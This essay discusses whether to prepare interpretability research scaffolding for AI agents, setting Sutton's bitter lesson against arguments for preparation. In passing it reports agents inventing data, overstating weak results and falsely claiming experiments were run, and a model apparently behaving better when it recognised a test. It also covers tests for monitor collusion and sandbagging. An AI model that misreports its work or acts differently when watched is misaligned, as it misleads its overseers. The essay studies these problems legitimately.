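# The bitter-lesson objection to preparing interpretability research for future AI

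## What researchers are preparing for AI to use

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training data, but training sets its billions of numerical weights, and nobody writes down what those weights compute. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, under which someone understands a network's mechanisms if they can use their knowledge of those mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

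Until recently, people did nearly all interpretability research by hand. Some researchers now spend part of their time on research scaffolding, meaning the workflows, tools, libraries, test data and checks that would let AI systems do the research. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good use of time. The bitter-lesson objection, named after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that stronger models will bypass whatever people designed around the limits of weaker ones.

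### A circuit with twelve nodes

In the programming language Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A language model trained on Python code learns to do this. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, studied how. To make this easier, they trained models in which most weights are zero (in the sparsest, all but about one in a thousand), so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) that could still choose the right closing mark. It had 12 nodes, which are single neurons or channels that carry information between layers, and 9 connections.

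This circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark in two steps. Early in the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, while another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that moves information from one position in the text to another) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the string must close.

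This explanation could be wrong, so the researchers tested it by switching components off, which is called ablation. They froze each node's activity at its average over the training data, so that it carried no information about the current text. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, but it did much worse when they froze only the circuit. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

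This kind of knowledge can reveal unnoticed faults. The same researchers found that a model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. It did, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

### Why some researchers expect AI to do most of it

Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, even though they had chosen tasks that seemed simple and used models built to be easy to interpret. Ordinary networks are messier. In GPT-2 small, which is old and tiny by current standards, one much-studied circuit uses 26 attention heads just to identify the indirect object of a sentence. At that rate, researchers will not be able to interpret a whole frontier model by hand.

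Interpretability research also suits automation. In a talk titled *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, the speaker called the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running code or tools and reading the results. Another reason to automate the work is to keep pace with research that makes AI more capable. One premise of the essay *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* is that developers will automate that research, while safety research is already neglected by comparison.

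Researchers automated some steps of interpretability work years ago, using language models to describe individual neurons and search algorithms to find the part of a network relevant to a given task. Even so, Sharkey and colleagues judged in January 2025 that automating the whole existing procedure would not yield satisfactory explanations. Agents have since taken on more of the reasoning. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes competing hypotheses about an internal feature, tests them with prompts written for that purpose, and also looks for new features.

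In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents circuits that had already been located and asked what each component did. They ran the same agent program, HyVE, on four language models. The best of the four put 79% of components in the right category, and a different one correctly described the overall task of 83% of the circuits. The models did worse at writing descriptions of single components, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses and failed later, when they had to design a test or get its code to run. The circuits were mostly toy ones with about two components each, though one of the four models also correctly explained 8 of 10 components in an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model.

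### Full understanding or measurable tasks

How AI labour should be used depends on the goal of interpretability, which researchers disagree about. Leo Gao, lead author of the quotation-mark study, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the goal should be to understand fully how neural networks work. Gao compares this to fixing a faulty program with a proper debugger instead of scattered print statements, because a debugger exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and thinks a method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works. Gao thinks progress can be measured, for instance by testing whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest such measures, which Gao sees as room to improve.

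Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering for a pragmatic one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report disappointment with progress towards the earlier goal, including their own, and propose that researchers measure their work on proxy tasks, which are concrete problems in today's models that stand in for a safety problem expected in later ones. Their leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what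 was happening in the model.

The ambitious goal looks more achievable if AI can do most of the work. One reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes calling a line of research promising if it could produce useful results given ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour, and adds that work done now might help prepare for that labour. Another reply raises a problem that AI labour alone would not solve. A network contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, so a person who wants to answer arbitrary questions about it will have to delegate, and it is unclear in what sense that person understands the network.

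Pragmatists also have a use for agents. Nanda and colleagues say one of the field's successes is that some investigations are now systematic enough for agents to run. They also welcome work on infrastructure and datasets, provided someone has first identified the problem it would solve. Both camps therefore have reasons to prepare, but they would build somewhat different things. Ambitious researchers need strict tests of whether a circuit is faithful to the network, while pragmatic researchers have more use for something such as a model with a deliberately implanted goal that agents must uncover.

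In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reopened the argument with an optimistic essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so researchers must train a second model to untangle them before studying them. But the essay attributes the apparent tangle in early image models mostly to ordinary, fixable faults, and proposes studying neurons directly, with agents running the experiments in bulk. According to Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford thinks this is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. If Cammarata is right, agents could skip the untangling step, and tools built for it would be much less useful.

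### Six kinds of preparation

People use "scaffolding" for things that have little in common beyond their purpose. This section distinguishes six kinds, because an argument against one may not apply to another.

**Decompositions** divide research into fixed steps or roles that people choose in advance. In January 2026 Fazl Barez proposed an elaborate one in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, with eight research questions that correspond to the stages of a pipeline. The paper's running example is a doctor who asks why their AI system recommended against surgery for a 72-year-old patient.

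1. The system turns the question into rival hypotheses. Perhaps age lowered the recommendation directly, or perhaps age activated a more general representation of risk, which then did so.
2. It locates the components that made this particular answer depend on age, and ablates them to check that they matter.
3. It tests the hypotheses against each other with cases on which they disagree, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.
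4. It explains the result in medical terms: the model gave the patient's age more weight than the strong vital signs.
5. The doctor objects that age should count for less here. The system tries several edits to the model on a held-out set of cases, and picks the one that fixes the fault with least damage elsewhere.
6. It verifies the edit, checking among other things that the model has not simply begun to rely on date of birth instead.

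The remaining two stages monitor for false statements and test whether the correction survives hostile prompts and further training. If the fault persists, the system returns to step 2 and looks for components it missed. The system is only a proposal. Barez fixes the order of the stages in advance, but an agent chooses the tools used within them. One of those tools is itself a trained model that answers questions about another network's activity.

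**Primitives** are basic operations that an agent can call in any order. Khan and colleagues supply a small library of them. Some functions show what a component attends to or how active it is. Others do ablation or activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. The agent may use these functions, write its own code, or do both. The study also includes a decomposition, HyVE's loop of observation, hypothesis and validation, which is applied to every component. The loop is part of the harness, the program that runs around a model and controls what input the model gets, which tools it has and sometimes which steps it takes.

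**Agent-specific tools and prompts** compensate for the habits and weaknesses of current agents. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several that the company uses. Its agent, Scribe, works in a live computational notebook, where it can load a large model once and correct a failed step without starting again. Other agents act as critics because research agents like Scribe tend to be too optimistic. They have invented data to get around a bug, presented weak results as meaningful, and accepted a suspicious 100% accuracy at face value. Goodfire expects many of these faults to disappear as models improve, and advises teams not to get too absorbed in building "for agents". Barez suggests prompts with worked examples that remind the agent to estimate side effects after every edit.

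**Shared infrastructure** covers the libraries, model access, computing and records that many researchers or agents use, whatever their method. Khan and colleagues built their primitives on TransformerLens, an interpretability library that dates from 2022, well before agents like HyVE existed. Gao and colleagues added to this infrastructure by releasing their sparse models, the circuits found in them and code for displaying those circuits.

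**Verified data** consists of examples whose answers have been checked independently of the system under test. Most networks have no such answers, so Khan and colleagues used 84 small networks from an earlier collection. Its makers had compiled short programs into networks, then retrained each network so that its weights resembled those of a naturally trained model while the known circuit stayed in place. Khan and colleagues traced components back to the original programs and labeled 163 of them with their true roles. They left out two networks that implement the indirect-object task, because an agent might remember the published answer instead of working it out.

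**Evaluators** are procedures that score research results. When verified data supplies an answer, an evaluator scores how close an explanation comes to it. In the same study, a program compares the agent's category for each component with the recorded one, while two language models grade the written descriptions and the lower grade counts. The researchers found substantial agreement between those grades and human ones. Most real research has no answer key, so an evaluator must examine the work itself. The one presented in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* reruns experiments to see whether they reproduce and tests whether findings extend to new cases. But evaluating agents also make serious mistakes. For example, some claim that ablation studies were run when the code shows they were not. The speaker thinks that automation will not advance the field unless evaluation is partly automated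 too, but concedes that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

### A team with one year

Suppose that a small team wants agents to search for circuits in language models. It has one year, and enough people to build one thing properly. By the time it finishes, the agents will probably run on stronger models than those available at the start. The team has six candidates, one of each kind:

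- **Decomposition:** a fixed routine that every agent must follow, from defining a behaviour through finding the relevant components and describing each one to a final validation.
- **Primitive:** a well-tested function that ablates any chosen set of components and returns the change in the model's performance.
- **Agent-specific tools and prompts:** a notebook interface with standing instructions and a critic, all tuned to the mistakes of the model that the team uses now.
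- **Shared infrastructure:** a common service that loads open models, gives access to their internal activity and keeps a record of every experiment.
- **Verified data:** a collection of networks whose circuits the team knows because it put them there.
- **Evaluator:** a program that takes a proposed circuit, reruns the supporting experiments on fresh inputs, and scores whether the circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

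## The objection: stronger models will bypass what was built for weaker ones

The team with one year has to choose among its six candidates without knowing what next year's models will be able to do. The argument for expecting those models to bypass much of the team's work starts from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

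### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject by a large margin. He attributes this to computation becoming exponentially cheaper for decades, so that far more of it becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Yet researchers tend to work as though the amount were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

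His first example is chess. Most researchers tried to program human understanding of the game's special structure, but the system that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, which proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. Go programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

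Sutton finds the same pattern outside games. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Entrants that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and even less built-in knowledge, with huge training sets. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, cylinders and other features they had chosen. Modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image make no difference.

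Built-in knowledge helps at first because it makes up for computation that researchers do not yet have. Sutton argues that it later holds them back because it tends to complicate methods in ways that make extra computation harder to use, it takes up time that could go into general methods, and researchers become attached to it. He also thinks the world is too complex for people to build in everything that matters, so a system needs ways of making discoveries more than it needs the discoveries people have already made.

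Sutton does not think that knowledge and computation conflict in principle. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning should work together, but that people fond of existing knowledge have in practice tended to dismiss learning. He also recalled a recent post in which he had cut the lesson to 26 words, saying roughly that researchers should not let human knowledge distract them from methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. He added that an algorithm can be as fancy as its designers like if it can scale without more human input. Large language models improved enormously by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite, and Sutton expects this reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually.

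### What agent developers say about harnesses

Sutton's essay does not mention interpretability or tools for AI researchers. Developers of language-model agents applied its argument to harnesses. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models (models trained to think at length before they answer), did so in June 2025 in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. In his view, "the ideal harness is no harness", and harnesses are a crutch that models will outgrow.

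At the time, people were testing language models by having them play Pokémon, usually with a good deal of supporting software, called a harness. Brown opposed testing OpenAI's models this way and preferred to have the company's o3 model play without a harness, accepting that it would not get very far. He argued that developers should then improve the model's general abilities, which would also improve its play.

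Brown's main evidence was what reasoning models had done to earlier scaffolds. Before these models existed, developers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o or similar models many times to get something like reasoning out of them. OpenAI then trained models to reason, so users could ask them the same question without a scaffold, and Brown said that adding one often made the results worse. He expected the scaffolds that people were building on top of reasoning models to become unnecessary as models improved. He expected the same of routers, which are programs that decide which model should handle a request, though he allowed that he could be wrong about those.

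Brown said that a harness is worth having today if it improves a product today. He advised developers not to spend six months on something that they might throw away six months later. One of the hosts replied that everyone gives this advice but nobody has concrete suggestions for how to follow it.

Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, sees much the same choice. According to notes on an interview with Cherny, *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, the Claude Code team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall. Cherny uses "scaffolding" for all the code that is not the model, and describes a constant trade-off between engineering work that might extend the model's abilities by 10–20% in some domain and waiting for the next model. In a transcript of the interview, *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he advises founders to build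 for the model that will exist in six months. No part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier, because the team kept rewriting it. This is good evidence that scaffolding does not last, but it also means that the team repeatedly found scaffolding worth writing, even with Sutton's essay on the wall.

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes the process as absorption, in which training moves abilities from the harness into the model's weights and engineers then delete the code that used to supply them. McAteer still thinks harnesses were worth building, and credits joint improvements in models and harnesses for agents starting to work well around the end of 2025. McAteer expects one kind of harness to remain, the kind that manages the attention of the people supervising the model.

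Other developers also expect some parts of their scaffolding to last. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed another 80. In the survey, 67.9% rated it effective to separate durable scaffolding from mechanisms that merely compensate for current models' weaknesses. One interviewee predicted that the next model release would not replace context management (choosing what information the model sees) or fast verification, but might well replace shallower scaffolding.

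All these predictions are about harnesses, and Lyu and colleagues treat "scaffold" as a synonym for "harness". The predictions may not hold for test networks or computing services.

### The objection in five premises

None of these developers was discussing interpretability. The objection to research scaffolding combines what they say about harnesses with Sutton's account of AI research, and it can be set out in five premises:

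1. The preparation encodes how today's models have to work.
2. Models improve quickly compared with the time it takes to build the preparation and use it.
3. Stronger models organise the work at least as well by themselves.
4. Stronger models then ignore the structure that people imposed, or it gets in their way.
5. The people who built it had better uses for their time.

The premises do not all cover the same kinds of preparation.

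| Premise | Covers | Covers in part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encodes how today's models work | Decompositions; agent-specific tools and prompts | Primitives and evaluators that assume a particular method |
| 2. Models improve quickly | All six kinds | |
| 3. Stronger models organise the work | Decompositions; agent-specific tools and prompts; primitives | Shared infrastructure; verified data; evaluators |
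| 4. Structure is ignored or gets in the way | Decompositions; compulsory tools and prompts | Evaluators that reward the wrong thing; verified data used for training |
| 5. Better uses for the time | All six kinds | |

**Premise 1** describes two of the team's candidates well. The fixed routine for finding circuits is built on the assumption that agents cannot plan an investigation, and the notebook interface comes with a critic and instructions aimed at one model's mistakes. The ablation function requires no assumption about agents, since it does the same thing to a network whichever agent calls it. A primitive can still depend on assumptions about networks. An example would be a tool built around the untangling step that Cammarata wants to skip.

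**Premise 2** applies to everything that takes time to build, but it counts against a particular candidate only when combined with premise 1 or premise 3. A better model makes the notebook's critic less useful, because the critic exists to catch the old model's mistakes, but it does not change which circuit the team planted in a test network.

The objection depends mostly on **Premise 3**, and Brown's story about reasoning models is good evidence for it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) connects a version of this premise with Sutton's essay, presenting it as a hypothesis that a capable enough model could construct useful procedures for itself and would gain little from those that developers supply. Earlier work by the same researchers had suggested this, since a better model or more reasoning effort often made a bigger difference than the choice of agent program. In the newer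 experiments, however, supplied procedures still made a difference to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. A harness calls a model many times, keeps track of the answers and uses them to decide what to ask next. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of such a procedure but be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. A model may therefore need to be larger to reproduce the harness internally than to run the individual steps. This limits what a given model can do without a harness, but the team's fixed routine could still be bypassed, because the next model may well be larger, and an agent that can write code could write the calling program itself.

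Agents may not be good at writing such programs. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the results and full logs of their pilot experiments and asked it to revise the research scaffold so that the same failures would not recur. It put too much weight on a single observation, and it made broad changes and swapped rules throughout in ways that didn't seem to address the underlying problems. This shows that an agent can be good enough to use a scaffold and still be poor at designing one, though one attempt with one model is little evidence about the models of a year later.

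The premise is weaker for infrastructure, data and evaluators, where organising the work is only part of what the team provides. An agent can write a library, but someone has to give it computing power and access to the models it studies. If an agent also plants circuits in networks and writes the program that scores its own search for them, the same misunderstanding could affect both the answer key and the answers, and nobody would find out from the score.

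Premise 4 combines two outcomes, one much worse than the other. If agents ignore the ablation function and write their own, the team has lost some time. If the harness forces every agent to use the fixed routine, a strong agent may do worse than it would have done with nothing. Sutton had the second outcome in mind when he wrote that built-in knowledge eventually "inhibits further progress". *Freehand* (Luo, 2026) also has it in mind when it calls preset harness decisions a crutch for weaker models and a cage for frontier ones. Only structure that an agent cannot refuse can do this kind of harm. This includes evaluators, because an agent cannot opt out of the procedure that scores it.

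**Premise 5** turns a prediction about obsolescence into advice. Brown could decline to build a harness for Pokémon because his company was improving the model, but the interpretability team cannot make frontier models stronger. It could study networks by hand, wait, or follow Jacob Steinhardt, who takes the bitter lesson as a reason to train AI interpreters directly. Short-lived work isn't necessarily a mistake. Marius Hobbhahn expects later models to overtake most preparation and still argues for doing it.

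### Whether the lesson applies to tools and data

Sutton was writing about knowledge that researchers "build into their agents". The fixed routine is close to this, because it gives an agent people's ideas about how an investigation should go, much as early chess programs contained people's ideas about how to play. The ablation function and the shared computing service are more like laboratory instruments than knowledge, and little in Sutton's essay counts against instruments.

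The winning methods in Sutton's examples also depended on things people had prepared. The 1997 chess system used special hardware and software, and deep learning in speech recognition needed huge training sets. Game-playing programs needed rules that defined legal moves and determined who had won, and researchers kept those rules when they discarded the advice on how to play.

Brown makes a similar distinction in the Latent Space interview, where a host asked whether a check for legal chess moves would count as a harness. Brown was happy to give the model an optional tool for checking whether a move is legal. He objected to letting the model take back a move that turned out to be illegal, since a robot that breaks something cannot undo the action. By this reasoning, he should not object to an optional function for ablating components.

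Search and learning also need a way to score results, so that a search program can compare the positions it reaches and a learning program can identify which changes improved it. In Go, the score ultimately comes from the result of each game. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that planning works in Go because programmers know what each move does, and in mathematics because proof-checking software such as Lean determines what follows from each step. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he rejected the idea that imitating people gives language models a good prior for learning from experience, saying that a prior has to be a basis for actual knowledge.

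Interpretability has no measure of success as clear as winning a game. Researchers can test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient, or whether an explanation predicts what a network will do, but somebody has to choose the test and decide how much it proves. So a stronger model might take over planning experiments, as premise 3 predicts, and still need an evaluator to learn whether its explanations are true. This is the main reason to doubt that the objection applies to all six kinds of preparation.

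Brown might reply that the score doesn't have to be precise. He pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that writes research reports, as proof that models can do well where success is hard to define. He thinks people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, even if nobody can say exactly what the best one would be, and that this is enough for progress. It is less likely to be enough in interpretability, because a false account of a circuit can be as clear and plausible as a true one. Readers can't reliably judge an account without checking the experiments.

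Evaluators and data can still introduce human assumptions. The second, less often quoted lesson of Sutton's essay is that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He meant this as advice about what to build into AI systems, but it is awkward for interpretability research, which looks for simple descriptions of what networks contain. If the team's evaluator gives higher scores to smaller circuits, agents will find small circuits even in networks that spread the computation over thousands of components, and more computing power will only make them better at finding such circuits.

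Networks with planted circuits raise a similar problem, because the team can plant only the kinds of circuit it has thought of. Sutton criticized synthetic data for a related reason, telling Sequoia Capital that relying on it is a big mistake because the program that generates it can only describe a small world. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, added that people have to decide which synthetic data is good, so their expertise becomes the bottleneck. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, he said, experts would first have to work out what the right training data was.

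Whether networks with planted circuits resemble natural ones matters more for training than for testing. An AI interpreter trained on them might learn to report such circuits in networks that don't have them. But if an agent misses a circuit that the team planted in a test network, something is wrong with the agent, even if the network is unlike a natural one. Success is weaker evidence, because the agent might still fail on an ordinary model.

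### Two replies to the bitter lesson

Christopher Potts, who doubted Cammarata's claim, has answered another argument against interpretability that draws on Sutton's essay. Some sceptics say that improvements to AI based on interpretability will not last, because scaling a simple system always beats customising one with human knowledge. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that such improvements need not be highly customised.

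Potts's example is positional encoding, which tells a language model where each word comes in a text. Early transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, used absolute encodings, with a separate code for each position. Researchers studied how the models used these codes, identified the codes' limits, and found schemes that scaled better, which helped make today's very long context windows possible. According to Potts, simply scaling up the absolute encodings would not have been enough.

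Potts describes this research as interpretability only "in a broad sense", and it looks more like careful engineering analysis than a search for circuits. Even so, it shows that people can study a system closely and find something general that makes better use of computation, which is all that Sutton's 26-word version requires. An evaluator that reruns experiments on fresh inputs meets this standard because it can do more checking as computing gets cheaper. The component labels that Khan and colleagues traced back by hand meet it less well, because each new set takes more human work.

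Michael Nielsen, writing as an interested outsider to the field, questions how much the essay's examples prove. He regards Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, as a hybrid of search and human expertise. It examined up to about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For example, if a rook was blocked by a pawn of its own side that might capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the credit it would have had for an open file. The Deep Blue team considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

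AlphaZero, which DeepMind built about twenty years after Deep Blue, taught itself chess from the rules alone. This supports Sutton's view that general methods win "ultimately", but Nielsen objects that the word could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that in 1997 Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program built on AlphaZero's approach. The objection to research scaffolding also leaves the timing open. A fixed routine might be useless to the agents of 2030 and still be the best thing the team could build for the agents it will have next year.

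Human knowledge also seems to last longer in some fields than in others. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. In lattice field theory, a branch of physics, and in protein folding, progress came from combining machine learning with known facts such as symmetries. Interpretability researchers can define exactly what it means to ablate a component, but their ideas about how to search for a circuit are mostly rules of thumb. On Rezende's view, the bitter lesson would apply much more to the team's fixed routine than to its ablation function.

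Nielsen treats the bitter lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind, and doubts that anyone can answer such questions reliably from first principles. That makes experiments with current agents a better guide to the team's choice than the history of computer chess.

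## The case for preparing: some of what is built outlasts any model

People who raise the bitter-lesson objection predict that preparation will become obsolete and advise spending the time on something else. Four main arguments oppose that advice. One is compatible with nearly all of the prediction. The other three concern definitions, shared libraries and data, which may outlast any model.

### A head start for each new model

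Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wrote *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* in April 2025. He expects almost all of the preparation to be "bitter-lessoned" by AI systems as good at safety research as the best human researchers, but he still wants people to do it. He is aiming for a head start of at least a few months, so that researchers can use each AI system to make the next one safer as soon as they have it. If they waited for a suitable model before they started building, they would spend part of its short useful life getting ready to use it. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a similar worry from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety work might lose half the benefit of faster AI to such delays and other frictions, even on optimistic assumptions.

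Hobbhahn distinguishes between automating a pipeline, where AI carries out a procedure that people have designed and adapts it a little to each case, and automating research, where AI also comes up with the ideas. Interpretability has many pipelines. For example, once researchers have settled how to label a feature (a pattern of internal activity that stands for something), a model can label thousands of features from the texts that activate them, then check how often the labels are wrong. Research automation ranges from trying small variations on a known method, such as swapping one mathematical function for another, to inventing a new approach to interpretability. Hobbhahn expects inventing a new approach to be much harder to automate than a typical project to make AI more capable. When he wrote the post, he thought that many safety pipelines were ready for automation but doubted that models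 were good enough to automate research.

A pipeline of this sort is a decomposition, so the bitter-lesson objection applies to it directly. Hobbhahn's answer is to build pipelines into which people can plug any new model. He compares them to the coding tool Cursor, which gets better at coding on the day a new model comes out. His worked example is monitoring, in which one AI model watches another for harmful actions. Before the new model exists, developers prepare several things:

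- tests of whether it would collude with the model it is supposed to watch
- a way to detect whether it is deliberately doing badly on tests
- tests for serious misalignment
- automated procedures, such as simulated attacks, in which they will use it.

When the new model arrives, researchers first check that it is not underperforming on purpose, since that would make the other test results worthless. If it passes every test, they start using it in the prepared procedures the same day. Khan and colleagues did something similar in their circuit study. They ran one agent program on four language models, and could presumably run it on a fifth.

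A strong model can be easy to plug into a pipeline and still may not help, because the pipeline's fixed steps can hold it back. Hobbhahn partly allows for this by proposing that people hand over more of the pipeline as models improve, until agents also do the narrow conceptual work and people only steer and verify.

Other items on Hobbhahn's list have little to do with the limits of models. Physical security can take months or years to improve. Organisations are slow to change their habits, and a safety team that wants a large share of a company's computing power has to persuade the company in advance. Cheap AI labour would not speed these things up much. Hobbhahn also wants safety methods that predictably improve with more computing power, and asks which method could turn a billion dollars' worth of computing into more safety. This is close to Sutton's standard. Hobbhahn suggests, for example,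 a $2.5 million grant for automating a single safety idea, with $400,000 of it reserved for a series of runs that each cost twice as much as the last. If the results do not improve reliably with spending, the organisation closes or tries again on a similar budget.

The value of a head start depends on how long the preparation takes. jacquesthibs, a commenter on Hobbhahn's post who was raising money for an organisation to do this work, estimated that setting up all the infrastructure could take more than two years. The developers of Claude Code had replaced all of their code within six months. Two years of work fitted to one model's habits could go out of date several times before anyone used it. The preparation still worth considering is work quick enough to throw away, whose value is a matter of arithmetic, and work that does not depend on the model.

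### Definitions that let others automate

Erik Jenner worried that he might be doing his interpretability research too early, because future AI could speed up much of the work and people might not strictly need the results to use the first such AI safely. If both are true, the work should wait. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* also suggests that researchers might put off some large projects until agents can carry out the researchers' detailed plans.

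Jenner thought two other kinds of work were better uses of the time. One is developing less speculative techniques for using early, powerful AI systems safely. The other is work that is hard to automate safely but, once done, lets people automate further work. His example of the second kind is finding the right definition of a good explanation in interpretability. People could then safely let AI search for explanations that satisfy it.

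Causal scrubbing, one of the definitions he mentions, shows how this would work. An explanation of a network implies that some differences in its internal activity do not affect the behaviour being explained. In the quotation-mark circuit, for example, one neuron is supposed to carry only whether the opening mark was single or double. If so, the model should still close the string correctly when researchers replace that neuron's value with its value from an unrelated text that opens with the same kind of mark. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that an explanation permits and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A program can do this for any number of explanations, whether people or AI systems proposed them.

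An agent that chooses its own standard may choose one that its explanations happen to meet, which is a reason for people to settle the definition first. Hobbhahn similarly thinks the main preparation for automating the discovery of entirely new approaches to interpretability is to become extremely clear about how to evaluate them. He notes that people had struggled with this for about five years.

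Researchers have not yet settled on how to test a circuit. They usually ablate everything outside it, but they can replace the ablated activity with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that this choice alone can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. A thousand agents optimising for one version of the test might produce a thousand circuits that fail another. This supports Jenner's view of where human effort should go, but it also means that the team with one year could build its evaluator on a definition that researchers later abandon.

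Jenner had two reservations of his own. Conceptual research is hard to do without experiments, so people may need to run some now even if AI could run them faster later. He also did not trust his forecasts of which research AI would automate early, and thought that researchers should perhaps not change their plans very much because of them.

Sources disagree somewhat about the order of work. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and proposes doing a huge amount of it to help automate the rest safely. But a commenter on Hobbhahn's post warns that automating empirical research without its theoretical foundations could set off AI self-improvement with no framework that would hold up for superintelligent systems. The commenter thinks automated interpretability is especially likely to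 cause this, even if it has some important benefits.

### What has happened to shared libraries

Interpretability researchers have built shared infrastructure for long enough to see how it ages. Most experiments require pausing a network partway through its computation, reading or changing some values, and letting it continue. TransformerLens made this convenient by rewriting each model in one common form, so the same experimental code worked on all of them. NNsight keeps the model's original code and inserts the experiment as the model runs.

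In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain why they separated the experiment from running the model. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied weak models, which scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. They suspected that engineering difficulty was part of the reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. NNsight can send an experiment to NDIF, a shared service that keeps large models loaded and runs many researchers' experiments on the same copy. NDIF lists 32 papers that used these resources. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European cluster designed to be compatible with NDIF, so researchers can use the same interface on different machines.

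TransformerLens has had to change its basic design. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that every new model architecture had to be fitted into the library's own implementation, which took a lot of work and could introduce bugs if the result diverged from the original model. The library fell behind the models people wanted to study. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the original code from Hugging Face, where most open models are published, and wraps it in an adapter. It supports 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0.

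Researchers could keep much of their code. TransformerLens lists the calls that work exactly as before, including those that record a model's activity or change some of it during a run. Larson plans to remove the old loading system eventually, and is developing a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters. NNsight has changed less visibly. Its November 2026 release loads language models through a class with a different name from the one in the 2024 paper, but a researcher still opens a block of code, edits a value inside the model and saves the result.

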